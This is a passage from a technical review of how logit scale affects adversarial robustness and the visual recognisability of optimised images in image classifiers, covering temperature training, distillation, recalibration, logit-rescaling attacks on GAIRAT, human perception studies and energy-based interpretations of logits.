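The method sets the standard classifier's temperature to zero, which gives its top class a probability of 1. If the standard classifier predicts "dog" and the robust one predicts "cat", the combination predicts "cat" only when the robust classifier's margin, its probability for cat minus its probability for dog, is more than (1 − w)/w. With w = 0.75, that threshold is one third. On unaltered photographs, the robust classifier's mistakes tend to have margins below the threshold, so the standard classifier corrects them. Under attack, the robust classifier's correct predictions often have margins above the threshold, so the combination uses them.

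To separate the two cases further, Bai and colleagues put the robust classifier's logits through a nonlinear transformation:

z′ = s · sgn(u) · |u|^p, where u = GELU(standardised z + c)

GELU pushes negative values towards zero, and a power p above 1 shrinks small values and enlarges big ones. The constants c, p and s come from a quick search on a small set of images.

For example, the logits (3, 0, 0), where one class is clearly ahead, and (0, 3, 2.5), where two classes are close, have margins of 0.71 and 0.18 after standardisation. With c = −0.5, p = 3, s = 4 and a plain cut-off at zero in place of GELU, the margins become 0.87 and 0.08. Multiplying the logits by α could not move the margins in opposite directions, because a larger α raises both and a smaller α lowers both.

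On CIFAR-100, the combination was 7.86 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images than the best robust model without mixing, and 0.87 points less accurate under a version of AutoAttack adapted to it. However, the transformed logits would probably be a poor objective for generating images, because a very low initial logit for the target class falls in the flat part of GELU, where there is almost no gradient to raise it.

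### Keeping the logit values and changing the classes

Researchers can use distillation to separate the sizes of the logits from the classes they belong to. Seguin and colleagues trained a fresh ResNet-18 (the student) to match the ten logits of a robust ResNet-18 (the teacher) on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The student's training included no adversarial examples, but it reached 30.4% robust accuracy, so the teacher's logits must carry a lot of information about how to be robust.

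To find out which logits mattered, they kept the k largest logits of each training image and altered the rest. In one version they replaced the remaining logits with their average. In another they shuffled them among the remaining classes, which preserves every value but destroys the information about which other classes the image resembles. The results were similar. Keeping the top three logits preserved almost 80% of the student's robust accuracy, and preserving about 99% required the top seven.

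They then kept the top logit in place and shuffled the other nine. The student still had some robustness, which could have come from the teacher's confidence in each image or from its mistakes, since the teacher mislabelled 19.6% of the training images. To find out which, they corrected the mistakes by swapping the logit of the teacher's answer with that of the true class. Finally, they assigned the robust teacher's logit values to classes in the order that a standard network ranked those classes.

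| What the student had to match | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher's logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top logit in place, other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values, standard network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

This is the best evidence here against small scale as the cause. For each training image, all four sets of targets contain the same ten values, and so have the same largest logit, the same gap and the same confidence. The students' robust accuracy still ranges from 30.4% to zero, so small logits in the training targets are not enough to make a student robust. However, the students may not have reproduced those values on test images, especially when the targets were shuffled at random and so could not be predicted from the image.

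The differences also began early in the network. Seguin and colleagues perturbed copies of an image by up to 8/255 and measured how widely the copies spread out at each layer. In the students with no robustness, the copies spread widely in the early layers, as they did in a standard network. Multiplying the logits would not reduce that spread, because it changes only the network's final output.

One result does seem to support the idea that small logits cause the effect. A student gained almost 40% robust accuracy from a teacher at epoch 20 but none from a teacher at epoch 200, even though the older teacher was still robust. Seguin and colleagues attribute this to the older teacher's large logit gaps on the training images. But an overfitted teacher also makes fewer mistakes on those images, and in the shuffling experiment, correcting the mistakes removed the remaining robustness. Dividing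 the older teacher's logits by a constant before distillation would help separate the two explanations.

The scale of a teacher's logits does affect how much a student can learn from its probabilities. With a teacher from epoch 100, matching the logits directly gave about 25 percentage points more robust accuracy than matching the softmax probabilities. When one logit is much larger than the others, the other probabilities are all close to zero, which hides most of the differences between them. Raising the temperature makes those differences visible again. The student can then learn more from the probabilities, but the robust teacher already had that information.

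Seguin and colleagues suggest that the information in a robust network's logits reflects visual similarity. For a few photographs, they looked for others with similar logits. In the robust network, the matches had similar colours and shapes, even when they came from other classes. In the standard network, the matches mostly shared the class but looked quite different. The comparison was made by eye on five examples, but the pattern would help to explain recognisable changes. If a network gives similar-looking images similar logits, raising one class's logit far above the others should require a visible change to the image.

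### Training methods that change the scale

Researchers have also tried to get robustness by controlling the logits directly. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class from the usual probability of 1. With ten classes, for example, the target might be 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 91 ≈ 4.5, whereas with the usual target it keeps falling as the gap grows. Logit squeezing adds a penalty on large logits to the loss.

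Label smoothing and logit squeezing both seemed promising at first. Seguin and colleagues' review of earlier work says that several later studies found that label smoothing obscured the gradients and resisted only a few attacks, and that others questioned the robustness of logit squeezing. Shafahi and colleagues argued in 2019 that neither method is enough alone, but that combining them with Gaussian noise on the training images gives substantial robustness. If so, much of the effect may come from the noise, since Kaur and colleagues got recognisable changes from a noise-trained network without either method.

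Training at a high temperature instead makes the logits larger. If the loss divides the logits by T = 100, they must be 100 times as large to give the same confidence during training. Removing the temperature afterwards makes the network extremely confident.

Xuan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then set the temperature to 1 for testing. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares logits directly. Both attacks had an l-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255.

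| Training temperature | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The PGD column is not a believable measure of robustness. At T = 100, the accuracy under PGD is well above the 75.28% of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, which was trained with a much more elaborate method. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduces the accuracy to 37.32%, so most of the apparent gain in robustness is not real.

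Even 37.32% may be far too high, because this version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was rather weak. At T = 1, it left accuracy at 19.19%, while PGD reduced it to zero. Xuan and colleagues did not report results for AutoAttack or for PGD on recalibrated logits. They acknowledge that their networks are not robust to targeted attacks, and they count DLR as one because it aims at the nearest rival class.

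Xuan and colleagues attribute the resistance to PGD to a high training temperature, which they say leaves an image about equally far from all the wrong classes and so gives an untargeted attack no clear direction. This may contribute, but saturation is a simpler explanation. They set the temperature to 1 for the test, which they say keeps the attack's gradients from weakening. But for a network trained at T = 100, this makes the logits 100 times larger than those used in the training loss. Dividing the logits by 100 before running PGD would be an easy way to check for saturation.

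Xuan and colleagues got a more modest result by training on unaltered and adversarial images together and using a high temperature only in the loss for the unaltered ones. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. The gain is small enough that it could be real, but testing with PGD alone can't confirm it.

### How much survives recalibration

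Text classifiers provide a cleaner test of whether an apparent gain comes from logit scale. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) used the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their attacks replaced words or altered letters, and used the classifier's confidence to decide which changes were working.

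They first made a trained classifier extremely confident by multiplying its logits by a large constant. This could not have changed its true robustness, but its measured robustness roughly tripled under some attacks. When the confidence is always close to 100%, useful changes are hard for an attack to distinguish from useless ones.

To undo this, they chose a new temperature that made the classifier's confidence fit its accuracy on separate data. They ran the attack on the recalibrated copy, then tested the altered reviews on the original classifier. The table gives accuracy under three attacks:

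| Classifier | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Logits greatly enlarged | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| The same, after recalibration | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Trained at T = 1 with gradient normalisation, after recalibration | 18.79% | 21.36% | 21.11% |
| Trained at T = 200 with gradient normalisation, after recalibration | 26.83% | 31.49% | 35.18% |

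Almost all of the gain from enlarging the logits disappeared. The same happened with DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method whose gradient normalisation step had accidentally made the classifier overconfident. The classifier's accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack fell from 66.73% to 22.89%.

Part of the gain from training at T = 200 remained after recalibration, with accuracy on unaltered reviews about one percentage point lower. Raina and colleagues think this is because the high temperature pushes the logits further apart, which makes it harder for an attack to change the predicted class. But a uniform increase in the gaps would not move the decision boundary, so the training must also have changed something else.

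There were only two classes, so the mix of classes in the gradient can't have caused the effect. The size of the training steps and the weight given to difficult examples are more plausible causes, since Xuan and colleagues show that temperature changes both.

The remaining gain may still be an overestimate. Raina and colleagues made a classifier extremely unconfident, and recalibration failed on it, leaving 31.52% accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack. When they instead searched for the temperature that made the attack most successful, accuracy fell to 21.98%. The T = 200 results in the table used ordinary recalibration, not this search.

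### An attack that rescales the logits

The best-known case of this problem in image classification involves a network with unusually small logits. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights each training image according to how many PGD steps it takes to change the image's predicted label. Images that need fewer steps get more weight, on the theory that they are closer to the decision boundary.

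Hitaj and colleagues attacked a GAIRAT-trained network with PGD on CIFAR-10, multiplying the logits by α before the softmax. They used this scaling only to find the perturbations, which they then tested on the unchanged network. For comparison, they ran the same attack on networks trained with ordinary adversarial training and with friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 0.031, about 8/255.

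| Training | 20-step PGD, α = 1 | 20-step PGD, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The figures for α = 1 come from the papers that introduced each method, and GAIRAT's figure for α = 10 comes from a network that Hitaj and colleagues retrained, so small differences between the columns may not be meaningful. But Hitaj and colleagues also tried values of α from 0.01 to 100, and the attack was strongest at α = 10 for GAIRAT and at α = 1 for the other two methods. A PGD attack with 40 steps and five random starts gave similar results, with GAIRAT's accuracy falling from 50.32% to 43.27%. Simply running PGD for longer, with 200 small steps, barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

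Hitaj and colleagues say that the larger α restores the gradient. For GAIRAT, the mix of classes contributing to the gradient probably matters more than the gradient's size, because PGD takes steps of a fixed size. The gaps between GAIRAT's logits are so small that the attack at α = 1 pushes towards several wrong classes at once. Raising α to 10 concentrates the attack on the wrong class with the highest logit. For networks with larger gaps, the same factor can saturate the loss, which would explain why it weakened the other attacks.

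Kanai and colleagues later tested GAIRAT with AutoAttack and found it less robust than ordinary adversarial training, with 37.7% accuracy against 48.0% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. GAIRAT had concentrated the logit gaps near zero, including those for easy images. In this comparison, the network with smaller gaps was less robust. Seguin and colleagues found the opposite when they compared adversarial with standard training.

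A better predictor was the gap relative to the slopes. Kanai and colleagues flagged an image as potentially vulnerable if

z_y − z_k* < ε · ( max over k of ‖∇z_k‖₁ + ‖∇z_y‖₁ )

where y is the correct class and k* its nearest rival. If the two gradient norms on the right are both 30 and ε is 8/255, the right-hand side is 1.88, so an image with a gap of 2 passes. As in the Lipschitz certificate, α cancels. Methods with many flagged test images had low robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

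They also tried to make the gaps larger on purpose. Their method, SOVR, replaces cross-entropy on the most difficult training images with the one-versus-the-rest loss:

−z_y + Σ_k log(1 + exp(z_k))

This loss penalises small gaps more heavily. SOVR raised robust accuracy from 48.0% to 49.4% and increased the gaps without increasing the gradient norms. Applying the new loss to more of the images kept increasing the gaps, but robust accuracy peaked at 40% of the images because overfitting worsened beyond that. Larger gaps can therefore accompany either higher or lower robustness, depending on what else changes.

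### What to expect in the images

These results measure accuracy under attacks with small budgets. The only figure Hitaj and colleagues include plots accuracy against α, and they published no perturbed images. Even if they had, changes of 8/255 would have been too faint to show whether scaling produces more recognisable features.

The tests do help to predict what a long targeted optimisation would produce. Greatly enlarging a standard classifier's logits may make it resist PGD. But raising the target logit in steps of fixed length should still produce the same noise as before, so the apparent robustness is no reason to expect a recognisable ship.

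The effect of training at a high temperature is harder to predict because it changes the weights. Helland and VanHoudnos got slightly clearer patterns from a network distilled at T = 100, which suggests some effect on the gradient's direction, though much less than adversarial training has. GAIRAT lost its advantage but kept a good deal of genuine robustness, so it may well produce recognisable changes. However, its small logits are no reason to expect better changes than ordinary adversarial training gives.

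Robust accuracy doesn't perfectly predict recognisable features either, because the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence produced cat-like features despite having little robustness. A more direct test would be to optimise images against the four students that Seguin and colleagues trained. If small logits in training are enough, all four should produce recognisable changes. If the changes depend on robustness, the student that matched the unaltered logits should do best, and the two with almost no robust accuracy should produce mostly noise.

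## What a larger logit looks like in the image and to human viewers

To connect logits with visible features, some researchers have reconstructed images from logits, while others have changed images to raise a logit and then asked people what they saw.

### Reconstructing an image from its logits

Image classifiers keep much more information than they need to name the class, so logits differ from one photograph of a beagle to another. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to reconstruct photographs from their logits alone. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

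For a photograph with logits z, the generator produces

x̂ = G(z, n)

where n is a list of 120 random numbers. These supply details that the logits leave open, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The logits affect the generator at each of its normalisation layers. Such a layer standardises the activity y of each channel, then stretches and shifts it by amounts that depend on z:

y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean) / (standard deviation) + β(z)

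Here γ and β are small networks that learn along with the rest of the generator. The discriminator gives each pair of an image and a logit vector the score

D(x, z) = (w + Wz) · Ψ(x)

where Ψ(x) is a list of features that it computes from the image. The part with w measures whether the image looks real, and the part with Wz measures whether it fits the logits. Training pushes this score up for real photographs paired with their own logits and down for generated images, while the generator learns to make images that score highly.

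Teterwak and colleagues did this for a standard ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3, an older architecture, without changing the classifiers' weights. They then showed four people pairs of reconstructions and asked which was closer to the original. Across 64 photographs, they chose the robust ResNet's reconstruction over the standard ResNet's 76.5% of the time. The robust ResNet's reconstructions were also closer to the originals by LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity, with an average distance of 0.314, compared with 0.376 for the standard ResNet.

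LPIPS is an unreliable substitute for human judgement here, though. An older reconstruction method scored slightly better on it, at 0.309, but people preferred the new method in 87.5% of choices. The older method was trained to minimise a loss much like LPIPS, which probably explains its good score.

When Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed images by following gradients, the robust network might have done better because its representation held more visual information or because its gradients were easier to follow. The generator never uses the classifier's input gradients, so the new result suggests that the information itself differs. That information goes beyond the class, since photographs that the robust classifier had labelled wrongly were reconstructed about as faithfully as the others.

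### Halving and doubling every logit

Teterwak and colleagues then multiplied all of a photograph's logits by the same factor before passing them to the generator, keeping the random numbers n fixed. They used five factors, from 10^−0.3 (about a half) to 10^0.3 (about two).

For the robust network, rescaling the logits changed almost only the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction, and the objects stayed the same. For the standard network, brightness hardly changed except at the extreme factors, but the content shifted slightly, and a coral reef changed shape. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that the direction of the robust network's logit vector represents the content of the image, while its length represents contrast and sharpness. They find this sensible because a robust classifier is less confident about blurry, low-contrast pictures.

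Doubling the logits given to a trained generator is different from changing the classifier's logit scale α. If one doubled the classifier's logits before training the generator, the generator could halve the weights it applies to z and produce exactly the same images. In the test, the generator had already learned which images go with which logits, so doubling them produced the sort of image that normally has larger logits. The result describes how one robust network responds to different photographs, and it doesn't imply that multiplying the network's output would sharpen anything.

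Adding a constant to every logit had a similar effect. The constant does not change the softmax output, so minimising the training loss does not require a classifier to use it. But shifts between −0.3 and 0.3 changed the contrast and sharpness of the robust network's reconstructions, and larger shifts seemed to merge three hockey players into one. Contrast can therefore affect the logits without affecting confidence.

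To test the link in the reverse direction, Teterwak and colleagues brightened and darkened photographs, computed the new logits, and found the constants that best approximated them when added to or multiplied by the original logits. For the robust network, the best additive constant rose steadily with brightness. The best multiplier was less closely related to brightness, rising only near the unaltered image. For the standard network, it was highest at the unaltered image and fell in both directions. When they blurred or sharpened the photographs instead, both constants rose with sharpness in both networks, and by much more in the robust one.

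However, the printed equation for the multiplier is

original logits = altered logits × scale

Under the equation as written, a scale above 1 for a sharpened photograph means that sharpening made its logits smaller. The reconstructions suggest the opposite, so the equation may be the wrong way round. Until someone checks, this experiment supports a link between sharpness and logit size but leaves its direction uncertain.

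The reconstructions are also limited to 64 by 64 pixels, which hides fine detail, and to a single robust network. The four people compared reconstructions from unaltered logits, so the description of scaling's effects relies on the researchers' own inspection. The generator has also learned what photographs generally look like, so it will turn almost any logits into a fairly natural image, including doubled logits unlike any in its training data.

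The reconstructions also do not reliably keep the class. The robust classifier gave the same label to only 54% of the reconstructions of photographs it had labelled correctly, and the figure for the standard classifier was 49.3%. Passing reconstructions from doubled logits back through the classifier would show whether their logits are actually larger.

### Changing what people see

Targeted optimisation raises one class's logit rather than scaling the whole logit vector. Doubling the logits (3, 1, 0) gives (6, 2, 0), which points in the same direction. Raising only the logit of class 2 to 4 gives (3, 4, 0), which turns the vector by 35° and makes class 2 the most likely. If direction represents content, the image should change much more in the second case. In practice, the other logits also change because they depend on the same pixels.

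The early papers relied on their authors' judgement that such changes were recognisable. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with 119 people recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose one of nine animal classes, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The images came from a standard ResNet-50 and from three robust ones trained with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

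The photographs were optimised with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, mostly within an l2 budget of 30, which is enough to change every value in the image by about 20/255. The l2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130, and people can still recognise an object after random noise with an l2 norm of 30 is added.

With the network trained at a budget of 3, untargeted changes of length 30 led people to choose something other than the original class about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time. Targeted changes made with the standard network had no such effect.

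As another control, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target class, moving it the same distance as the changes made using the robust network. This did not raise the share of people choosing the target class above its starting level at any budget up to 30. The robust network's changes therefore affected people far more than equally large changes towards a real example.

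The effect did not depend much on the starting image. Viewers chose the target 51% of the time when the starting images were photographs of the same nine classes from a different source, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet. Starting from random noice gave 70%, although for some classes the images were often unconvincing. Viewers had to pick one of the nine answers, so a vague hint of legs might have been enough for "crab". A correct choice shows only that the target fitted better than the other answers, which is easier than naming it unprompted.

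People were also less sensitive than the networks. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt human answers as often as those of a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random seed. More robust training did not always increase the effect on people. The network trained at a budget of 3 had more effect than the one trained at 1, but the one trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less for a given budget. These results from people fit the peak at intermediate robustness that Srinivas and colleagues found for gradient maps.

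Gaziv and colleagues corrected their results for random answers, using trials in which people had to identify a circle or a triangle. Their experiment shows that raising a class's score in a robust network changes what people see. But they plotted human responses against the pixel budget, not the logit, so the results don't show how much change a given rise in the logit produces.

### Optimising the logit without its gradient

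Robust networks may do better only because their gradients are easier to follow. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) avoided gradients by using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and builds on the best ones, to find images with a high logit for a chosen class. They searched over the 4,096 numbers that control an image generator and took the logits from either a standard ResNet-50 or one trained against l2 attacks.

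Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 classes. They recognised the robust network's images about as accurately as natural photographs, but did relatively poorly on the standard network's, even though the generator had removed the fine, noisy patterns that usually appear in images optimised against a standard network. The same generator and search method produced both sets of images, so the difference must come largely from which images get high logits from each network, not only from how smoothly the logit rises during the search.

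Tausani and colleagues also searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference photograph but had nearly the same class logit. They measured the difference in the pixels, in a middle layer of the network or in a deep layer. People found the robust network's images easiest to recognise when the search maximised the pixel difference, and harder when it maximised the difference in deeper layers. For the standard network, the deep layer gave the most recognisable images, though these were still less recognisable than the robust network's.

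Two images can have similar logits for "cup" and still differ in how much they look like a cup. The logits matched only approximately, because the search balanced matching them against making the images different. In a related test on the robust network, the class logit fell by 34% on average from its maximised starting value. Differences in the logit could therefore explain part of the difference in recognition.

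### Predicting which photographs people recognise

Photographs of the same animal also vary in how hard they are for people to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) found that a robust ResNet-50's logit for the true class predicts this difficulty. Sixty-two people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 animals. They were right more often when the photograph had a higher logit.

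The robust network's logit predicted whether people would answer correctly with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.72. This means that, for a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, there was a 72% chance that the correct answer came from the photograph with the higher logit. A useless predictor would score 0.5, so the logit is helpful but far from exact. It predicted better than three earlier measures of image difficulty combined, and adding those measures to it brought no improvement. A standard network's logit predicted human answers much less well.

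Multiplying all the logits by α would not change the order of the photographs or the AUC. The finding is about differences between images within a network, so it is not a reason to prefer a network with larger logits overall.

Talbot and colleagues used the raw logit, which includes any constant shared by all 1,000 classes. In the robust network that Teterwak and colleagues studied, such a constant was related to contrast and sharpness. Part of the prediction might therefore reflect how clear a photograph is rather than how well the animal matches its class. Comparing the raw logit with the logit gap, which cancels the constant, would help settle this.

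### Making a photograph easier to recognise

The same experiment also raised the true class's logit to see whether people would classify the images more accurately. For a photograph of an antelope, for example, the optimisation changed the pixels to increase the antelope logit, within l2 budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Average human accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% at a budget of 20, cutting errors by more than a third. The gains levelled off at the larger budgets and were biggest for photographs that started with a low logit.

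Talbot and colleagues also tested ordinary photo enhancement, using two standard algorithms for improving contrast and colour and the automatic correction in Adobe Lightroom. None significantly affected accuracy, although they changed the photographs by average l2 distances of 43, 106 and 26. Better contrast alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, even if contrast affects a robust network's logits.

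A further comparison used other networks to guide the changes, at a budget of 20. Changes guided by a standard ResNet-50 had a negligible effect, as did those guided by a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and makes a network slightly more robust. Changes guided by a robust vision transformer helped people about as much as those guided by the robust ResNet-50, but needed extra processing to remove a visible grid left by the transformer's patches.

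With another 20 people, Talbot and colleagues compared maximising the true class's logit with minimising cross-entropy, both at a budget of 10. Maximising the logit improved human accuracy more. Minimising cross-entropy improved accuracy significantly on photographs the network had not seen in training, but not on its training photographs. Saturation could explain this, because a network is usually more confident about its training images. However, the two methods may not have moved the images equally far, even with the same budget, so the objective may not be the only cause.

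Some of the enhanced photographs had bolder contrasts around the animal or appeared to be in better focus. In one picture of an antelope, the buffalo behind it became blurred or almost disappeared, and in another, something like a second antelope appeared in the foreground. A larger logit can therefore come from strengthening what is already in the scene, removing distractions or adding things that were never there.

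### Learning from exaggerated images

Because recognising an animal doesn't require learning anything new about it, Talbot and colleagues also used enhanced images to teach people unfamiliar classes, such as four species of moth and four kinds of skin lesion. For these tasks, they optimised the images to raise the true class's logit relative to the average logit of its rival classes. The enhancement budget started at 8 and halved after each block of 16 trials, and enhancement stopped before the end of training. Some groups also saw high-logit photographs first, with harder ones added gradually.

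At the end, everyone took a test on randomly chosen, unaltered images. Guessing would give 25%.

| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the changes gradually reduced | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, easier images first | 49% | 44% |
| Unaltered, the easier selection in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
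| Enhanced and easier images first | 60% | 47% |

Most groups had around 30 people, so small differences between rows may not mean much. But people who trained on gradually weakening enhancements clearly did better on ordinary images than those who trained without them. So at least some of the enhanced features must be useful for classifying real moths and lesions.

Stronger enhancement did not teach people better. In a pilot with 16 people on the skin-lesion task, the enhancement started at a budget of 20 and did not significantly improve test performance. Talbot and colleagues suspect that people learned exaggerated features and then could not find them in ordinary images. At high budgets, images of benign moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This makes them easy to tell from melanomas, which are often irregular, but hides how varied benign moles are. An image with a very large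 logit can therefore be closer to a caricature than to a typical example.

### When logits and human confidence disagree

Logits correspond much less closely to human judgement on images chosen to expose disagreements between robust classifiers. Reznik and colleagues asked 60 people to choose between two classes for each image and mark their answer as certain, hesitating or a guess. They compared these answers with the difference between a classifier's logits for the same two classes.

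Their measure compares a person and a classifier on both the class they choose and how they rank images by confidence. It is near 1 if the two agree on both, and 0 if there is no relationship. Since it depends only on ranks, multiplying the logits by α would not change it. The four classifiers that the images targeted scored between 0.02 and 0.15. Even when people were certain, these classifiers chose the same class only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

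Selection explains part of this, since the other 17 robust classifiers scored between 0.28 and 0.52 on the same images. Predicting each person's answers from the other people's average response gave 0.74, so disagreement among people does not fully explain the shortfall. Across the 17 classifiers, higher robust accuracy was not associated with better agreement with people's answers.

The logit is a fair guide to whether people will recognise the class in ordinary photographs and moderately changed versions of them. But it can also be high for images far from the training images that people confidently put in another class.

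### The missing experiment on logit scale

No published study appears to have changed the logit scale of a fixed robust classifier and asked people to rate the resulting images. Teterwak and colleagues ran a similar scaling test, but they changed the input to a generator and collected no human ratings. Talbot and colleagues collected human answers but changed the objective, not the logit scale.

A proper test could use the existing robust ResNet-50 from Gaziv and colleagues to optimise the same photographs towards the same targets with α set to 0.1, 1 and 10. The steps should have a fixed length, and every image should end at a distance of exactly 30 from its starting point, since stopping at a set confidence would make the distance depend on α.

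When the objective is the target logit, all three values of α should give the same image apart from rounding. Comparing the files would check this without human viewers. With cross-entropy, the images could differ. Repeating those runs in 64-bit arithmetic would remove most of the rounding errors and show how much of the difference comes from the mix of classes in the gradient.

Viewers would then choose the object's name from a list that includes "none of these", and rate contrast and sharpness separately. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 55% one would take about 1,500 independent answers per condition, assuming a conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. Answers about the same image or from the same person are not independent, so the study would need more images and more viewers.

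A separate study should vary the temperature during adversarial training, where scale can change what the network learns. It would need to train several networks at each temperature and compare their images at the same distance and at similar robust accuracy. Otherwise, an effect of robustness could be mistaken for an effect of scale.

People could also rate the reconstructions that Teterwak and colleagues made from halved and doubled logits. If viewers named the objects equally well in both sets but found one set sharper, that would support the idea that a robust network's logit vector represents content by its direction and picture quality by its length.

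## Reading the logits as a probability density over images

Sharpening a photograph can shift all of a robust network's logits by the same amount. Softmax discards this shift, so the class probabilities stay the same. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) proposed using the discarded information to describe how probable the image itself is. On this view, changing an image to raise its "ship" logit moves it towards the most probable images of ships, and the logit scale controls how much more probable those images are than the rest.

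### From logits to a density

The proposal treats each logit as a negative energy, a term from physics, where low-energy states are the most probable. It defines a joint density over images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z

Z is the integral of exp(z_y(x)) over all possible images, added up over the classes, and it makes the total probability one. The density of the image alone is the sum over labels:

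p(x) = Σ_j exp(z_j(x)) / Z

Dividing the first by the second cancels Z and leaves the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions do not change. The cat photograph with logits (4, 2, 1) has a density of 64.7/Z. A photograph with logits (6, 4, 3) has the same class probabilities, but its density is e² ≈ 7.4 times as high.

Taking logarithms shows what raising a logit would mean:

z_y(x) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + log Z

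The logit can rise because the class becomes more certain or because the image becomes more plausible. Its gradient is also the gradient of log p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the density of images within the class, because the normalising constant Z and the frequency of the class do not depend on the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the method of Simonyan and colleagues therefore searches for a peak of this density.

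A peak of the density need not look like a typical sample. If 3,072 pixel values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the peak is a blank image, but a typical sample is noise at a distance of about 55 from it.

The definition also requires Z to be finite, which it is if every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, because a network's logits have a maximum over that range. If pixel values can grow without limit, Z can be infinite, as it is for a linear logit w·x. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty makes Z finite in the linear case, since exp(w·x − λ‖x‖²) is a bell curve centred on w/(2λ). Nobody can compute Z for a real network by integrating over every possible image, but gradient steps don't depend on its value.

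The assumption that this density resembles the distribution of real images is much harder to justify, because cross-entropy training fits p(y | x) to the data but not p(x).

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret showed that any function g(x) of the image can be added to every logit without changing the class probabilities, the loss or the gradient of the loss. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇z_k to ∇z_k + ∇g.

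Suppose an image has two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier computes z_cat = x₁ and z_dog = −x₁. Now add g(x) = 5x₂ to both logits:

| Gradient with respect to (x₁, x₂) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Dog logit | (−1, 0) | (−1, 5) |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Log-probability of cat, at (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

After the change, raising either logit as quickly as possible mostly means brightening the second pixel, although that pixel has no effect on the label.

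In terms of the density, adding g multiplies p(x) by exp(g(x)), apart from a constant. One can turn p(x) into any positive density q(x) by choosing

g(x) = log q(x) − log Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The same predictions are therefore compatible with a density that favours natural photographs and with one that favours noise.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier. They summed the activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer across channels, multiplied it by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the softmax probabilities unchanged. But Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight the important parts of an image, then highlighted the top left corner whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. When they applied Grad-CAM to the softmax probabilities instead of the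 logits, the modification did not change the heatmaps. Further training would not remove the added connection, because it has no effect on the loss.

The term g cancels in logit gaps, log-probabilities, cross-entropy, the DLR loss and the objective that Talbot and colleagues used for moths and skin lesions. But log p(x), the part of the logit that might make an image look plausible, cancels too. This could help to explain why Kaur and colleagues, and later Talbot and colleagues, got better results from raising the logit than from lowering cross-entropy. However, the class labels do not determine that part of the logit, so any benefit from it would have to come from the network's architecture and training. Gradient saturation, which does not involve densities, could also explain the difference.

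### How far adversarial training restricts the shift

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* argues that nobody can manipulate an adversarially trained network's gradients in this way, because the training loss depends on the attack and the attack depends on the gradients. This argument would work for an attack that maximised a raw logit, but it is wrong for the usual attacks, such as PGD. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which g does not change, so it finds the same perturbations and the network gives them the same probabilities. One could add 5x₂ to every logit of the most robust classifier available without changing its robust accuracy.

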